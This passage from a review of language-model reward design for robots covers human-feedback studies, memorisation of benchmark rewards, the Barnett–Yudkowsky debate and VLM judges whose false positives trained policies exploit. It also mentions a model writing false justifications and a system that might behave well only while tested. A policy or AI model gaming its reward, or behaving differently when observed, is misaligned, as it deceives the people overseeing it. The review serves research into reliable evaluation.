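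Those tests simulated a perfectly consistent person by using the benchmark's own score, its fitness function, to pick the best and worst candidates. ICPL therefore still relied on the fitness function, but received only these picks. It did about as well as a version of Eureka that had the same number of candidates and received the actual scores.

Volunteers then made the choices instead on five tasks. The table shows the highest score from repeated experiments (higher is better). The first column shows the results when the model wrote the same number of rewards without feedback.

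| Task | No feedback | Benchmark score chooses | Person chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −0.041 | −0.020 | −0.018 |
| Ant | 9.35 | 12.04 | 11.14 |
| Humanoid | 8.31 | 9.23 | 8.39 |
| Shadow hand | 9.48 | 13.23 | 10.74 |
| Allegro hand | 23.88 | 25.03 | 24.13 |

People's choices clearly helped on the ant and helped less on the Shadow hand. The gains on the humanoid and the Allegro hand were small compared with the variation between experiments. Much of the performance came without any feedback. The researchers left out a task in which a robot dog follows changing commands, because people couldn't tell from a video whether it was obeying.

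Human choice mattered more when no good metric existed. The researchers asked for a humanoid that jumps like a real person. The most common result was a robot that lifted one leg and pushed off with the other, which would pass any test based on leaving the ground. In the first round, a volunteer instead chose a robot that tried to use both legs but never left the floor. Later rounds produced a jump with both legs bent and the upper body lowered.

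Of 20 other volunteers, 17 preferred this jump to one from a search without feedback. A person had also picked the best video from that search, so the advantage came from revising rewards towards a person's choices and not just from having a person choose at the end. However, the comparison used only one pair of videos, and the volunteer who gave feedback had to wait several hours between rounds.

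### Letting the model write the test

Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, tried to remove the human-written metric. Their system, LEARN-Opt, receives a written description of the robot and a one-sentence objective. A language model uses these to propose a way to measure success and to write code that scores and ranks the trained policies. The system builds three such evaluators independently and combines their votes to choose the best reward in each round.

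The researchers ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times each on five tasks, using GPT-4.1 nano, a small and cheap model. Unlike LEARN-Opt, Eureka had the researchers' own metrics during its search. LEARN-Opt's best reward was still comparable to or better than Eureka's best on most tasks, and it did far better on opening a cabinet, where Eureka failed almost completely.

The average run was worse than the simulator's original reward on every task, for both systems. Cardenoso and Caarls therefore recommend running the search several times and taking the best result. But they used human-written metrics to identify the best of the ten. Someone without such a metric would need another way to find the good reward among ten, most of them poor. The written description also took human work, because the researchers assembled it from public documentation and the simulator's source code.

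The objectives were also easy to turn into metrics. "Make the ant run forward as fast as possible" names the quantity to measure. LEARN-Opt shows that a sentence can replace a fitness function when both contain the same information. It wasn't tested on goals such as a natural jump, where the fitness function would be hard to write.

BIRD provides the cleanest comparison between the two sources. Its two best methods differ only in whether the benchmark's reward or a VLM's rating ranks the candidates. The version with the benchmark's reward ranked first overall, and the version with the VLM ranked above most of the published methods that search with the benchmark's score. Searching with the same measure that later grades the result is an advantage, but a VLM working from the task description made up for much of its absence.

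### Whether the models remembered the answers

A language model might write a good reward for a benchmark because the benchmark's reward was in its training data. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes this as a serious problem for coding tests in general, since test material may overlap with the public code that developers train models on.

Ma and colleagues argue that GPT-4's training data was unlikely to include much about Eureka's two benchmarks, because the data ended in September 2021 and both benchmarks came out around then or later. This argument is good for the two-handed tasks but weaker for the Isaac tasks, several of which are new versions of old ones. Researchers had been balancing poles and training simulated ants for years, and had published many rewards for these tasks. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this, and they measured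 the correlations partly to check for it.

The correlations don't establish whether the language model was recalling existing rewards. They were higher on the simpler tasks that are more common in the literature, which could be due to recall or to simple tasks having only a few sensible rewards. A low correlation with one designer's reward also doesn't rule out recall of someone else's. The argument from dates doesn't apply to an extra test in which Eureka beat the official reward for a humanoid in OpenAI Gym, a collection of environments from 2016.

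Yu, Tan and colleagues argue that if GPT-4 had memorised the right rewards, it should have produced them without feedback, yet 30 rewards written without feedback generally did worse than ICPL's. This shows that feedback helped, but GPT-4 could still have remembered a decent published reward and improved on it. On three of the nine tasks, it wrote a correct reward without any feedback.

Newer models may have seen published reward functions during training. Ma and colleagues said in 2023 that they would publish Eureka's prompts and generated rewards, and Cardenoso and Caarls reused five of its objectives with a model released in 2025. Altering the task guards against recall better than relying on dates. Chen and Gombolay altered the ant task, and Sapora and colleagues created new grid-world tasks. Kwon and colleagues shuffled the payoffs and found some sign of recall in GPT-3.

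When a language model recalls a reward from its training data, the information about what is wanted comes from the human who designed that reward. Recall does no harm to someone who only wants a working robot, but it limits what the benchmarks show about goals that nobody has turned into code before.

### From robot rewards to human values

Russell expected machines to learn human values mainly from behaviour. If a language model can turn a sentence about a drawer into a usable reward, perhaps machines could learn these values from human writing instead.

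Writing has one clear advantage because it often gives the reasons for behaviour, which IRL has to assume. A language model's training text describes drivers who take the long way home for the view and others who take it because they don't know the short cut.

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, makes the general case without mentioning robot rewards. He argues against the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for arguing that advanced AI will be very hard to align with human interests. According to Barnett, MIRI's researchers used to think it would be hard both to specify a function that separates good outcomes from bad ones about as a person would and to get an AI to pursue what the function describes.

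He cites several of their illustrations of the first problem. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI used the story of Mickey Mouse and the enchanted broom, which is told to fill a cauldron and floods the room because the instruction leaves out everything else Mickey cares about. In an essay, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines someone wishing for their mother to be further from a burning building, without specifying that she should arrive alive and unhurt. Human values are complex, so any short list of them will have gaps like these.

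Barnett argues that GPT-4 already fills most such gaps. When asked whether an outcome is good, it usually gives a reasonable reply, and it generally does what people mean and not just what they literally say. He considers it important that anyone can read these replies. A system that privately understood human values might lie or stay silent, whereas a model that reports its judgements could serve as the function that MIRI thought would be hard to specify. His standard is the judgement of an average person, and he says he is not claiming that GPT-4 cares about human values.

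Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligent AI to have trouble predicting human judgements. In his view, the complexity of values matters because all of that detail has to get into the AI's preferences, and an AI can predict people's judgements accurately without sharing their preferences. He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be a real part of such a machine but were never the obstacle to building one. Barnett answered that he hadn't made the claim Yudkowsky was rebutting.

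One commenter restated Barnett's point as the claim that the goal no longer needs a long specification, because a program can call GPT and ask what is good. Another objected that a program could equally well phone a stranger and ask, and nobody thinks that solves alignment. A third answered that a stranger is slow and lacks context, while a language model could be built into the system and follow every step of the system's reasoning.

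Perhaps the most useful objection, from another comment, is that as a model learns more about the world, human values become easier to point to inside it, but so does every other goal. The outcome of training depends on whether the wanted goal becomes easier to reach than unwanted ones that would earn equally good results, and better knowledge of human values doesn't guarantee that it does.

### What robot tasks can test

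Robot reward design is a small working version of Barnett's proposal. A language model evaluates outcomes, and a separate learning algorithm trains a policy to score well on those evaluations. The policy can learn to open a drawer without the language model itself having that goal. Language models have turned short instructions into rewards, metrics and scores that often match what people meant, which gives some support to his narrower claim.

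The gap that Yudkowsky describes then falls between the reward and the policy. Even an exactly correct reward can train the wrong behaviour, as with the robot that stood tall and never learned to jump. The researchers could see that failure by watching the robot. A robot policy of this kind does not detect that it is being tested, so these experiments provide little evidence about a system that could recognise a test and behave well only while it lasted.

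They provide even less evidence about contested values. All 29 of Eureka's fitness functions measure physical quantities such as distances, angles, speeds and times. Two people who look at a drawer will agree on whether it is open, so a model can do well on such tasks without choosing between people who want different things.

People already agree less about how a robot should do a task than about whether it did the task. Two of BIRD's developers rated the same videos for whether the robot completed the task and how natural its movement looked. Their ratings correlated at 0.83 for completion and 0.54 for naturalness. Two raters are very few, and whether a gait looks natural is not a moral question. But BIRD's developers also point out that task descriptions usually leave out how to do the task, so the model has to fill in the part people agree on less.

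Where people disagree, it matters a great deal who supplied what the instruction leaves out. A model given only an instruction must rely on its training text and on whatever its developers rewarded during preference tuning. One commenter on Barnett's post suggested that the program might end up asking GPT what Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thinks is good.

A robot experiment could test this directly. Several people would ask for the same household task while wanting different trade-offs, for instance between speed and noise, and the researchers would check whether the robot behaved as each person wanted. Kwon and colleagues came closest to this test. Each of their ten users chose a negotiating style and had to label three examples to convey it.

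## False positives and policies that exploit them

Language models and VLMs make mistakes when they judge robots, and a mistake does more damage in a reward than in a report. A person reading a report with a few wrong verdicts can still see roughly how well the robot is doing, but a learning algorithm changes the robot's behaviour to repeat whatever earned a reward, whether or not the reward was deserved.

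Suppose a robot early in training succeeds in 20 of 1,000 episodes, and a judge rewards 90% of the successes and wrongly rewards 5% of the failures. The judge then rewards 18 successes and 49 failures, so 73% of the rewards go to episodes in which the robot failed.

This judge labels 94.9% of the episodes correctly, but a judge that always answered "failure" would label 98% correctly. If the robot succeeded half the time, the same judge would give 450 true rewards and 25 false ones. The ratio of false rewards to true ones is therefore highest when the robot has the fewest real successes to learn from.

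### Random errors and repeatable ones

If the judge's errors fell at random, the robot could still learn. For a policy with success rate $p$, the average reward per episode would be

$$0.9p + 0.05(1-p) = 0.05 + 0.85p$$

This rises with $p$, so the policy that succeeds most often still earns the most. The errors add noise and slow the learning down.

But a judge tends to repeat its mistakes. Suppose all 49 false rewards come from 50 episodes in which the gripper stops in front of the drawer and hides it from the camera. Hiding the drawer then earns a reward 98% of the time, compared with 90% for opening it. As training shifts the policy towards hiding the drawer, the judge's error rate on failures climbs from 5% towards 98%, although the judge hasn't changed. The original 5% depended on the behaviour of the robot that produced the test episodes.

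*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the general mechanism, in which strong optimisation pushes a policy towards behaviour that was rare in the evaluator's training data, where the evaluator's scores are least reliable.

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-VL-8B judge at every step whether a simulated robot arm had put a nut on a peg, and they trained a policy on its judgments. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. The model was more likely to reward an unfinished attempt than a finished one. On clips from successful demonstrations, it had judged the task finished in 5.3% of the clips that showed it unfinished and only 0.6% of those that showed it finished.

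### What similarity scores miss

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, looked for the source of false positives in embedding models such as CLIP. They fine-tuned these models on expert play in three game worlds, then altered matching pairs of trajectories and instructions so that they no longer matched. They reversed trajectories, put "do not" in front of instructions, swapped the order of two steps in only the trajectory or only the instruction, and cut one of the two short. The models' scores stayed high when they should have dropped sharply.

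In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the agent has to fetch a key and leave the room, agents collected these rewards across much of the room, even for falling off cliffs.

The researchers also compared the rewards with DEIR, a novelty reward that the agent receives for reaching unfamiliar observations. DEIR contains no information about the instruction. All the agents also received the game's own rare rewards. Pixl2R scores single frames, and ELLM- scores changes along the trajectory. The last three rows use a modified reward called BiMI or combine rewards. Higher scores are better.

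| Added reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Pixl2R and novelty | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI, and novelty | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

Both similarity rewards did worse than novelty alone, and no better than adding no reward. False positives may not fully explain this, because in Minigrid, whose abstract shapes look little like the models' training images, the agent also often received no similarity reward when it did reach its goal.

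Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FuRL*, found a similar problem with a simulated robot arm. In a door-opening task, the arm moved to where the gripper would be after opening the door, without touching the handle. The resulting image partly resembled success, so the reward gave the policy little incentive to move the arm away.

### Whether false positives do more harm than missed successes

Huang and colleagues argue that false positives harm learning more than false negatives, which are successes that go unrewarded. They tested this by corrupting a perfect reward for each subgoal in two ways. One version removed the reward from a percentage of the rewarding states. The other kept every correct reward and added a one-off reward of 0.1 at locations covering the same percentage of the map. The second version reduced the agents' final scores more.

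The two percentages aren't directly comparable, though. On a map with 1,000 locations and ten subgoals, a 10% error rate means one missing reward in the first version and 100 false ones in the second. The experiment shows that scattered false rewards can do a lot of damage, but not that one false positive is worse than one false negative.

Their theoretical argument treats the similarity score as an estimate of the reward still to come. If the estimate is suitably pessimistic, an earlier theorem limits how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one. A missed success only lowers the estimate, so the limit still holds, but a false positive can raise the estimate above the true value, and a single such state breaks the theorem's condition. Intuitively, an agent that gets credit for a step it hasn't completed will have to go back and do that step later, so it is further from the goal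 than its score suggests.

This argument is about a worst-case guarantee, and it assumes the agent still receives the game's own reward. When the judge is the only source of reward, a judge that misses every success is useless too, because a policy would learn nothing from it. In a task where a robot pulls a box with a stick, Qwen3-VL-8B correctly rejected all the unfinished demonstration clips that Gumbsch and colleagues showed it, but it also rejected all the finished ones.

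### Paying once, and paying less for common rewards

BiMI, the reward that Huang and colleagues propose, replaces the continuous score with a single payment for each instruction:

$$r = \max\big(\mathbb{1}[s \ge q] - f,\; 0\big)$$

$s$ is the similarity score, and $q$ is a threshold set so that a chosen share of correctly matched examples would pass. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[s \ge q]$ is 1 if the score reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. The last term, $f$, is the share of steps at which the instruction passed during the previous round of play. If "climb the ladder" passed at 40% of steps, whatever the agent was doing, the next pass earns only 0.6, compared with 0.99 for an instruction that passed at 1% of steps.

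For Pixl2R, the change tripled the score in Minigrid and raised it by 14% in Montezuma, but lowered it by 15% in Crafter. The paper's average improvement of 67% comes mostly from Minigrid. With novelty added, BiMI gave the best result in Montezuma by a wide margin and slightly outperformed novelty alone in Minigrid. In Crafter, novelty alone still scored far higher (19.7 against 11.0), so removing many of the false positives did not make the instructions worth using there.

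### Which faults persist in newer judges

Some of these faults come from embedding the instruction and the behaviour separately, which can lose a "not" or the order of two steps. A VLM that answers in text processes the instruction and the frames together, so it is more likely to connect a particular word to a particular event, though it can still fail to.

Newer models still give credit for partly finished tasks. Gumbsch and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B on clips of a robot whose task was to move a can into a container. The model marked the task as complete in 26.1% of the clips where it was unfinished, including some where the robot had only picked up the can.

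*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 VLM-based detectors on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources. It scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes a detector passes and the share of failures it rejects. Guessing scores 0.5, and the best detector, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. A detector that correctly classified 77% of successes and 77% of failures would give about 15 true rewards and 225 false ones in the 1,000 episodes above. The test didn't include the strongest models of late 2026, so current models may do better.

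Accuracy depended heavily on what the detector had to identify. The best detectors were right at least 90% of the time on one set of real-robot tasks, but none exceeded 60% on assembly tasks where success depends on small parts fitting together. On failures people created by perturbing or reversing successful recordings, Gemini 3 Flash reached 79%, which suggests some sensitivity to the kind of change that the embedding models missed. The benchmark doesn't test negated instructions.

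The researchers also read some of the reasoning written by Gemma-4-31B, the strongest open model in the test. It often described the evidence as unclear but passed the attempt anyway. In one video, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but the model wrote that the apple was clearly visible inside the bowl. Wrong answers came with longer reasoning than right ones, averaging 1,868 characters compared with 1,464. The reading was informal and covered a small share of the errors, mostly from one model.

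### Opening the wrong drawer

False positives can become more common even as the robot improves at its task. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The initial policy succeeded in 17% of episodes. In another 14% it failed but pulled the upper drawer further open. The researchers continued training this policy on scores from Robometer or RoboReward-8B, or on the simulator's own measure of task completion. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

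| Reward | Right drawer | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's measure | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The effect also appeared on a real arm. The robot failed and opened the wrong drawer in 8% of trials with the initial policy, 24% after training on Robometer's scores and 10% after training on the simulator's measure.

Developers usually check that the reward model separates successes from failures and that the success rate rises during training. Both checks would have passed here. Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. When the failure was a wrong-drawer one, it did so only 54% of the time, which is close to chance. The overall figure is higher because most failures achieve very little and are easy to score correctly.

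Luo and colleagues explain the spread with a standard result about training that penalises a policy for moving away from its starting point. The best policy under such a penalty is

$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

$\pi_0(\tau)$ is the probability that the initial policy produces episode $\tau$, $r(\tau)$ is the episode's score, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. When the penalty is strong, a type of episode becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all episodes.

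Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall, which implies about 0.18 for the remaining failures. If every episode scored the average for its type and $\beta$ were 0.5, successes would rise from 17% to 30%, wrong-drawer failures would rise from 14% to 23%, and the remaining failures would fall from 69% to 47%. A false positive can therefore spread even if it scores lower than a success, as long as it scores higher than the ordinary failures it replaces.

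The researchers tested this reasoning on a second task, stacking a red cube on a block with a decoy cube nearby, and made their predictions before training. The initial policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy competed directly with stacking the red cube. They predicted that Robometer's scores would favour the decoy in one of three arrangements. Training raised the rate of stacking the decoy from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and reduced it to zero in the other two.

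The difference between these results and those in FailBench, where the inspected detectors mostly noticed when a robot handled the wrong object, may partly reflect the type of error. Many wrong-object errors show up in an object's colour or shape, but telling an upper drawer from a middle one depends on position. The models also differ, since Robometer and RoboReward are fine-tuned and the FailBench inspection mostly covered a general model.

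### Raising the threshold

The simplest remedy is to require more confidence before giving a reward. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *VLAW*, which trains a robot on imagined attempts. A video model generates what the robot's cameras would show, a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B judges which attempts succeeded, and the policy learns to copy the successes. In a check of 40 attempts, the judge passed 8 of 18 failures and 15 of 22 successes when asked for a direct yes or no. The researchers therefore accepted an attempt only if the judge gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, and they report that this greatly reduced false positives.

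After two rounds, the average success rate on five kinds of real task rose from 46% to 87%. A policy that copied only its successful real attempts reached 75%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the threshold, because the imagined attempts also gave the first policy much more data.

A stricter threshold misses more successes. Suppose it lowers the catch rate in the 1,000 episodes from 90% to 60% and the false positive rate from 5% to 0.5%. The judge then gives 12 true rewards and about 5 false ones. This tradeoff suits VLAW, which generates 500 imagined attempts per task and can discard some good ones. On a real robot, replacing each discarded success takes more time on the hardware.

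Thresholds also don't help when a failure scores as high as a success. Robometer's standard training recipe ends an episode once its estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. When Luo and colleagues applied that test to drawer episodes, 89% of the wrong-drawer failures passed, compared with only 73% of the successes.

### Rewriting the instruction from demonstrations

Demo2Reward, the method that Gumbsch and colleagues propose, leaves the judge unchanged and rewrites its instruction, using three demonstrations per task in simulation and ten on a real robot. It cuts each demonstration into clips that all begin at the start and end at successively later moments. A clip counts as a success if the task is complete in its last frame. One VLM judges the clips. Another receives the current instruction, the error rates, a labelled demonstration and five clips that the judge got wrong, and writes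 a new instruction. The system keeps the new instruction $p$ if it improves this objective:

$$\hat{O}(p) = \text{TNR}(p) + 0.01 \cdot \text{TPR}(p)$$

TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the judge rejects, and TPR is the share of finished clips that it passes. Passing one more unfinished clip in every hundred is as bad as rejecting every finished clip.

For the can task, the objective rose from 0.749 to 1.007. An instruction that made the judge reject everything would score 1.000, almost as high, and a search that finds such an instruction rarely goes on to find a better one. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore run ten searches of 100 steps each and keep the best result.

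| Task | Unfinished clips passed | Finished clips passed |
|---|---|---|
| Can into container | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% |
| Nut onto peg | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% |
| Pull box with stick | 0% → 0% | 0% → 41.3% |
| Square nut onto square peg | 1.4% → 0% | 33.3% → 6.7% |

The zeros in the middle column are probably optimistic, because they come from the same demonstrations that the search used to choose the instruction. The failures in this test are also only the early stages of successful attempts, so they don't include mistakes such as opening the wrong drawer.

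The rewritten instructions still produced better policies, raising success rates by up to 40% on four simulated tasks. On one of those tasks, the policy did nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. On a real robot arm putting a lid on a pot, the policy matched one trained with a handwritten position test, and after about 100 episodes its success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction.

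Some of the instructions match the model's interpretation of the scene better than they match the task. One refers to a red stick, although the stick is blue. Two alternative instructions for closing a box require the box to be off the table, which the task doesn't involve. These instructions worked with the camera and objects in the experiment, but the researchers warn that the method could overfit if the visual conditions change.

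This method takes the goal from a sentence, whereas IRL infers it from demonstrations. Here the demonstrations help the judge detect when the robot has reached the goal.

### Training the judge on failures

Fu and colleagues correct an embedding model's rewards while the robot trains. They leave the model fixed and train two small networks on top of it, so that images from successful episodes score higher than images from failed ones. At first there may be no successes to learn from, because the faulty reward has trapped the robot. A second policy, trained only on the true task reward, therefore alternates with the first in controlling the arm until the robot has found enough successes. The method speeds up learning but still needs a reliable test for success throughout.

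VLAW trained its judge on 50 human-labelled real attempts for each kind of task because the original model wasn't accurate enough. RoboReward had used artificial failures for training.

Fine-tuning a model to recognise robot failures may not help it with other robots and tasks. All five fine-tuned detectors in FailBench scored below the models they started from, although two of the gaps were too small to matter. RoboReward-8B scored 0.62, and its starting model scored 0.68. Another detector, RoboFAC-7B, had a published accuracy of 80.6% on a test in which 79.7% of the attempts were failures. On a balanced sample from the same source, it rejected all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes.

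### Independent checks and their cost

A second judge helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. Navasardyan and colleagues combined their three best detectors by majority vote, which raised balanced accuracy from 0.76 to 0.78 and roughly tripled the cost. Balanced accuracy rose by a similar amount when Gemini 3 Flash first found the relevant part of the image and then judged a video cropped to it. Cropping corrected 223 wrong verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong.

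Luo and colleagues propose a check to run before training. It involves running the initial policy, labeling each episode, and comparing the average score of wrong-object failures with that of the episodes they would replace. The check correctly predicted the outcome in all nine studies where the researchers applied it, though they made two of the predictions after training. It can only flag kinds of failure that the initial policy already produces and that someone has thought to label.

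In simulation, the false reward can also be removed. After each episode, the system puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its original place, renders the images again and has Robometer score the new images. Opening the wrong drawer then looks the same as doing nothing. With this change, drawer training raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, similar to the results of training on the simulator's own measure.

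The remedies need different things from the developer:

| Remedy | What it requires | What it costs or misses |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter threshold | Some labelled attempts to set it | Discards real successes |
| Training on failures | Labelled failures, ideally from the same robot | May judge other tasks less well |
| Rewriting the instruction | 3–10 labelled demonstrations and 1,000 search steps per task | Misses failures that demonstrations never show |
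| Check before training | 120–512 labelled episodes | Gives a warning but no repair |
| Re-rendering the scene | A simulator and a second set of images per episode | Only covers objects the robot shouldn't have moved |

*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to judge robot policies, describes a trade-off between availability and credibility. Human judgement and explicit tests of the outcome measure the task more directly, but human judgement is expensive and a test works only where its measurements and assumptions hold. Learned judges are cheap to run, but their outputs are less trustworthy outside their training data.

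To limit human review, a learned judge can score every episode while a person checks a sample of the ones it rewards. In the first example, a person who watched 30 of the 67 rewarded episodes would expect to find about 22 failures. Thirty episodes drawn from all 1,000 would contain only one or two false rewards. Someone would have to repeat the review as training continues, because the policy may later exploit a mistake by the judge that was rare or absent in the first sample.

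## Rewards that state the wrong objective

A person who reviews rewarded episodes can catch a judge that labels failures as successes. Some reward functions have a different fault: they measure the robot's behaviour correctly but give the highest reward to behaviour nobody asked for.

Suppose a reward function gives a robot 1 point for every step its hand is at a drawer's handle and 50 points for opening the drawer. The hand starts at the handle, and the episode ends when the drawer opens or after 100 steps. The robot earns 40 + 50 = 90 points if it opens the drawer at step 40, but 100 points if it just holds the handle until time runs out.

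A bigger bonus is the obvious repair, but it doesn't help much. With a bonus of 70, opening at step 40 earns 110, which beats never opening. Opening at step 99 earns 169, though, so the robot does best by holding the handle for as long as it can. Discounting changes the sum. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a bonus of $B$, opening at step $t$ earns about

$$100\,(1-0.99^t) + B \cdot 0.99^t = 100 + (B-100)\cdot 0.99^t$$

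If $B$ is below 100, this rises with $t$ and the robot still delays. If $B$ is above 100, the robot should open the drawer at once. So the right bonus depends on a setting of the learning algorithm that the language model writing the reward may not know. Awarding the handle point only once, on first contact, avoids the problem.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, report on rewards that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote for DoorKey, a grid world in which the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One reward gave the agent 0.02 points for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal only about 5% of the time.

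### Faults that crash and faults that run

Some faults stop the program from running. In the 200 programs that Xie and colleagues read, GPT-4 used an attribute of the wrong class in 4–6% and invented an attribute in 2–3%. Sun and colleagues later measured how often generated reward code failed to run across 12 tasks. The rate was 48% for Text2Reward, 17% for Eureka, 12% for their own system, CARD, and 6% for Language to Rewards, which has a fixed menu of terms. Their study used a later version of GPT-4 and a different mix of tasks, so the 48% isn't directly comparable with the earlier one in ten.

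Such crashes are cheap to repair, but a program that runs with the wrong meaning goes straight into training.

Text2Reward's published samples include some rewards that state the wrong objective. In one, after a person asked the robot to let go of a stacked cube, GPT-4 added a 3-point bonus for releasing it. The code for the bonus runs only while the gripper is holding the cube, so the robot can never earn it. The revision still helped because another change rewarded letting go.

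In the reward code for a one-legged hopper's back flip, a comment says that rotation around the foot joint means a flip is happening. The function therefore rewards the joint's speed in either direction, which the robot could produce by wiggling its ankle. Another comment describes a penalty for touching the ground with anything but the foot, but the code checks the height of the body and the angles of two joints, not contact. The trained policy still succeeded at least 94% of the time, so a high success rate is weak evidence that the code does what its comments describe.

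In the grid worlds, Haiku sometimes mixed up the numbers that stand for actions or read information fields that didn't exist. Wang, Tang and colleagues then tried a prompt that listed all seven actions and every field. With that prompt, an automated check found no invalid actions or fields in any of the reward functions they evaluated from three models. The check can't detect a valid number used for the wrong action.

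### Weights and thresholds

Even when every variable is right, the model still has to choose the weight of each term. The expert-written reward that Chen, Lin and colleagues used as a reference for their four-legged robot has ten terms. Only two reward the robot for moving at the commanded speed. Most of the others penalise things such as bouncing, high torque, leg collisions and jerky actions. The weights range from 10 for exceeding a joint's limit down to 0.00000025 for joint acceleration. Acceleration can still matter despite its tiny weight, because the term squares the accelerations and can produce very large numbers. A model that hasn't seen typical values for a term has to guess its scale.

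Asking the model to explain its choices may not help. Zeng and colleagues describe a case in which the model in the Language to Rewards system set a four-legged robot's torso height to 0.3 m for a moonwalk, then explained that the value was "arbitrary" and needed adjusting. But the system's prompt gives about 0.3 m as the robot's normal standing height, so the model may have chosen a sensible value and explained it incorrectly.

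*Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Mo, 2026) reports that a numerical search over the settings of each reward term worked better than having the language model tune them. Such a search needs some measure of performance to guide it, and it can only rebalance the terms the model wrote, not add missing ones.

Thresholds raise the same problem. In a task where a robot pushes a chair to a target, one Text2Reward program gives a bonus once the chair is within 0.3 m, whereas the expert's reward requires it to be within 0.15 m. The instruction doesn't specify a distance.

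### Conditions the instruction leaves out

*OpenRUA* (Chu, Barr and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such gaps cause failures, though in agents that control a robot directly rather than in rewards. Claude Opus 5 wrote and ran control programs on three simulated benchmarks without seeing their tests for success. In 79 of the 413 failed episodes the researchers examined, the agent had completed the task as it understood it, but the test required something the instruction didn't mention. In another 19, the test contradicted the instruction. One such test required a mug 100 mm wide to fit into a 55 mm slot.

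Together these made up 24% of the failures, but the share ranged from 13% on one benchmark to 57% on another. The researchers assigned the causes by reading the records of a single model's runs, so the exact figures depend partly on their judgement. *JustRUA* (2026), a study similar to *OpenRUA*, also lists faults in the prompt or scoring among the causes of its agent's failures.

In 14 of the episodes, the agent pulled a drawer open by 62–136 mm and stopped because a bottle stood in the drawer's path. The bottle's owner might well prefer that, but the test checked only whether the drawer had opened more than 140 mm.

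A reward written from the same instruction could have the same gap. If the model sets the threshold for "open" at 100 mm, the policy can learn to stop there and still earn full reward. A separate fitness function would expose the mismatch, but someone would still have to decide which of the two was right.

If a reward leaves out a condition, a test that also leaves it out won't reveal the omission. Chu and colleagues warn that completing a task doesn't show that the robot did it safely, and some of the motions in their failed episodes would have hit the table. Chen, Lin and colleagues compared their walking policies mainly on how closely the robot followed the commanded speed. A policy that strained the motors could score as well on that measure as one that didn't.

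### When one model writes and judges the reward

Suppose a model leaves out a necessary condition in 10% of its rewards. If an independent judge misses one in ten of these omissions, only 1% of all the rewards have an undetected omission. If the judge misreads the instruction in the same way as the model, up to 10% do.

Li and colleagues note that when a model writes the check for a robot program, the same model often wrote the program. In Zeng and colleagues' method, GPT-4 likewise evaluates the behaviour that its own reward produced, using descriptions that contain only the names and values of that reward's terms. If GPT-4 left out a term for spilled water, the descriptions would omit the spill, and a different model reading them couldn't detect it either. Showing the judge a camera image would then help more than replacing it.

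*Auto MC-Reward* (2023), which generates rewards for the game Minecraft, uses a language model as a critic to review the reward code up to three times. The critic checks whether the code matches the writer's stated reasoning, meets the design requirements and takes account of the game. This can catch code that departs from the reasoning. But if the reasoning is based on a misreading of the task, code that follows it still passes the first check.

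A model can also repeat a wrong diagnosis. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, had Claude Opus 5 revise control programs for a robot arm. In a tool-hanging task, an agent that received only the outcome of each episode kept changing the final reaching movement, although the error was in its earlier estimate of where the wrench's ring was. The agent succeeded 7% of the time on new layouts, compared with 90% when the feedback covered each step of the program. On a syringe-packing task, however, feedback on the outcome alone worked better (90% against 50%). A model revising a reward instead of a control program faces the same problem of tracing a failure to its cause.

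Incorrect feedback can damage a reward that works. Wang, Tang and colleagues used a rule that issued a warning of reward hacking whenever the reward was high and the success rate low. Two running tasks had no test for success, so their recorded success rate was always zero and the warning appeared in every round. Haiku then removed useful terms from the reward. Revision can also make a reward worse without a false warning. In Sun and colleagues' tests, a third revision considerably lowered performance on two of nine tasks, perhaps because the model changed parts that already worked.

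None of these experiments compares a judge from the writer's model family with one from another family, which would directly test whether the writer and judge share errors.

### Rewording the request

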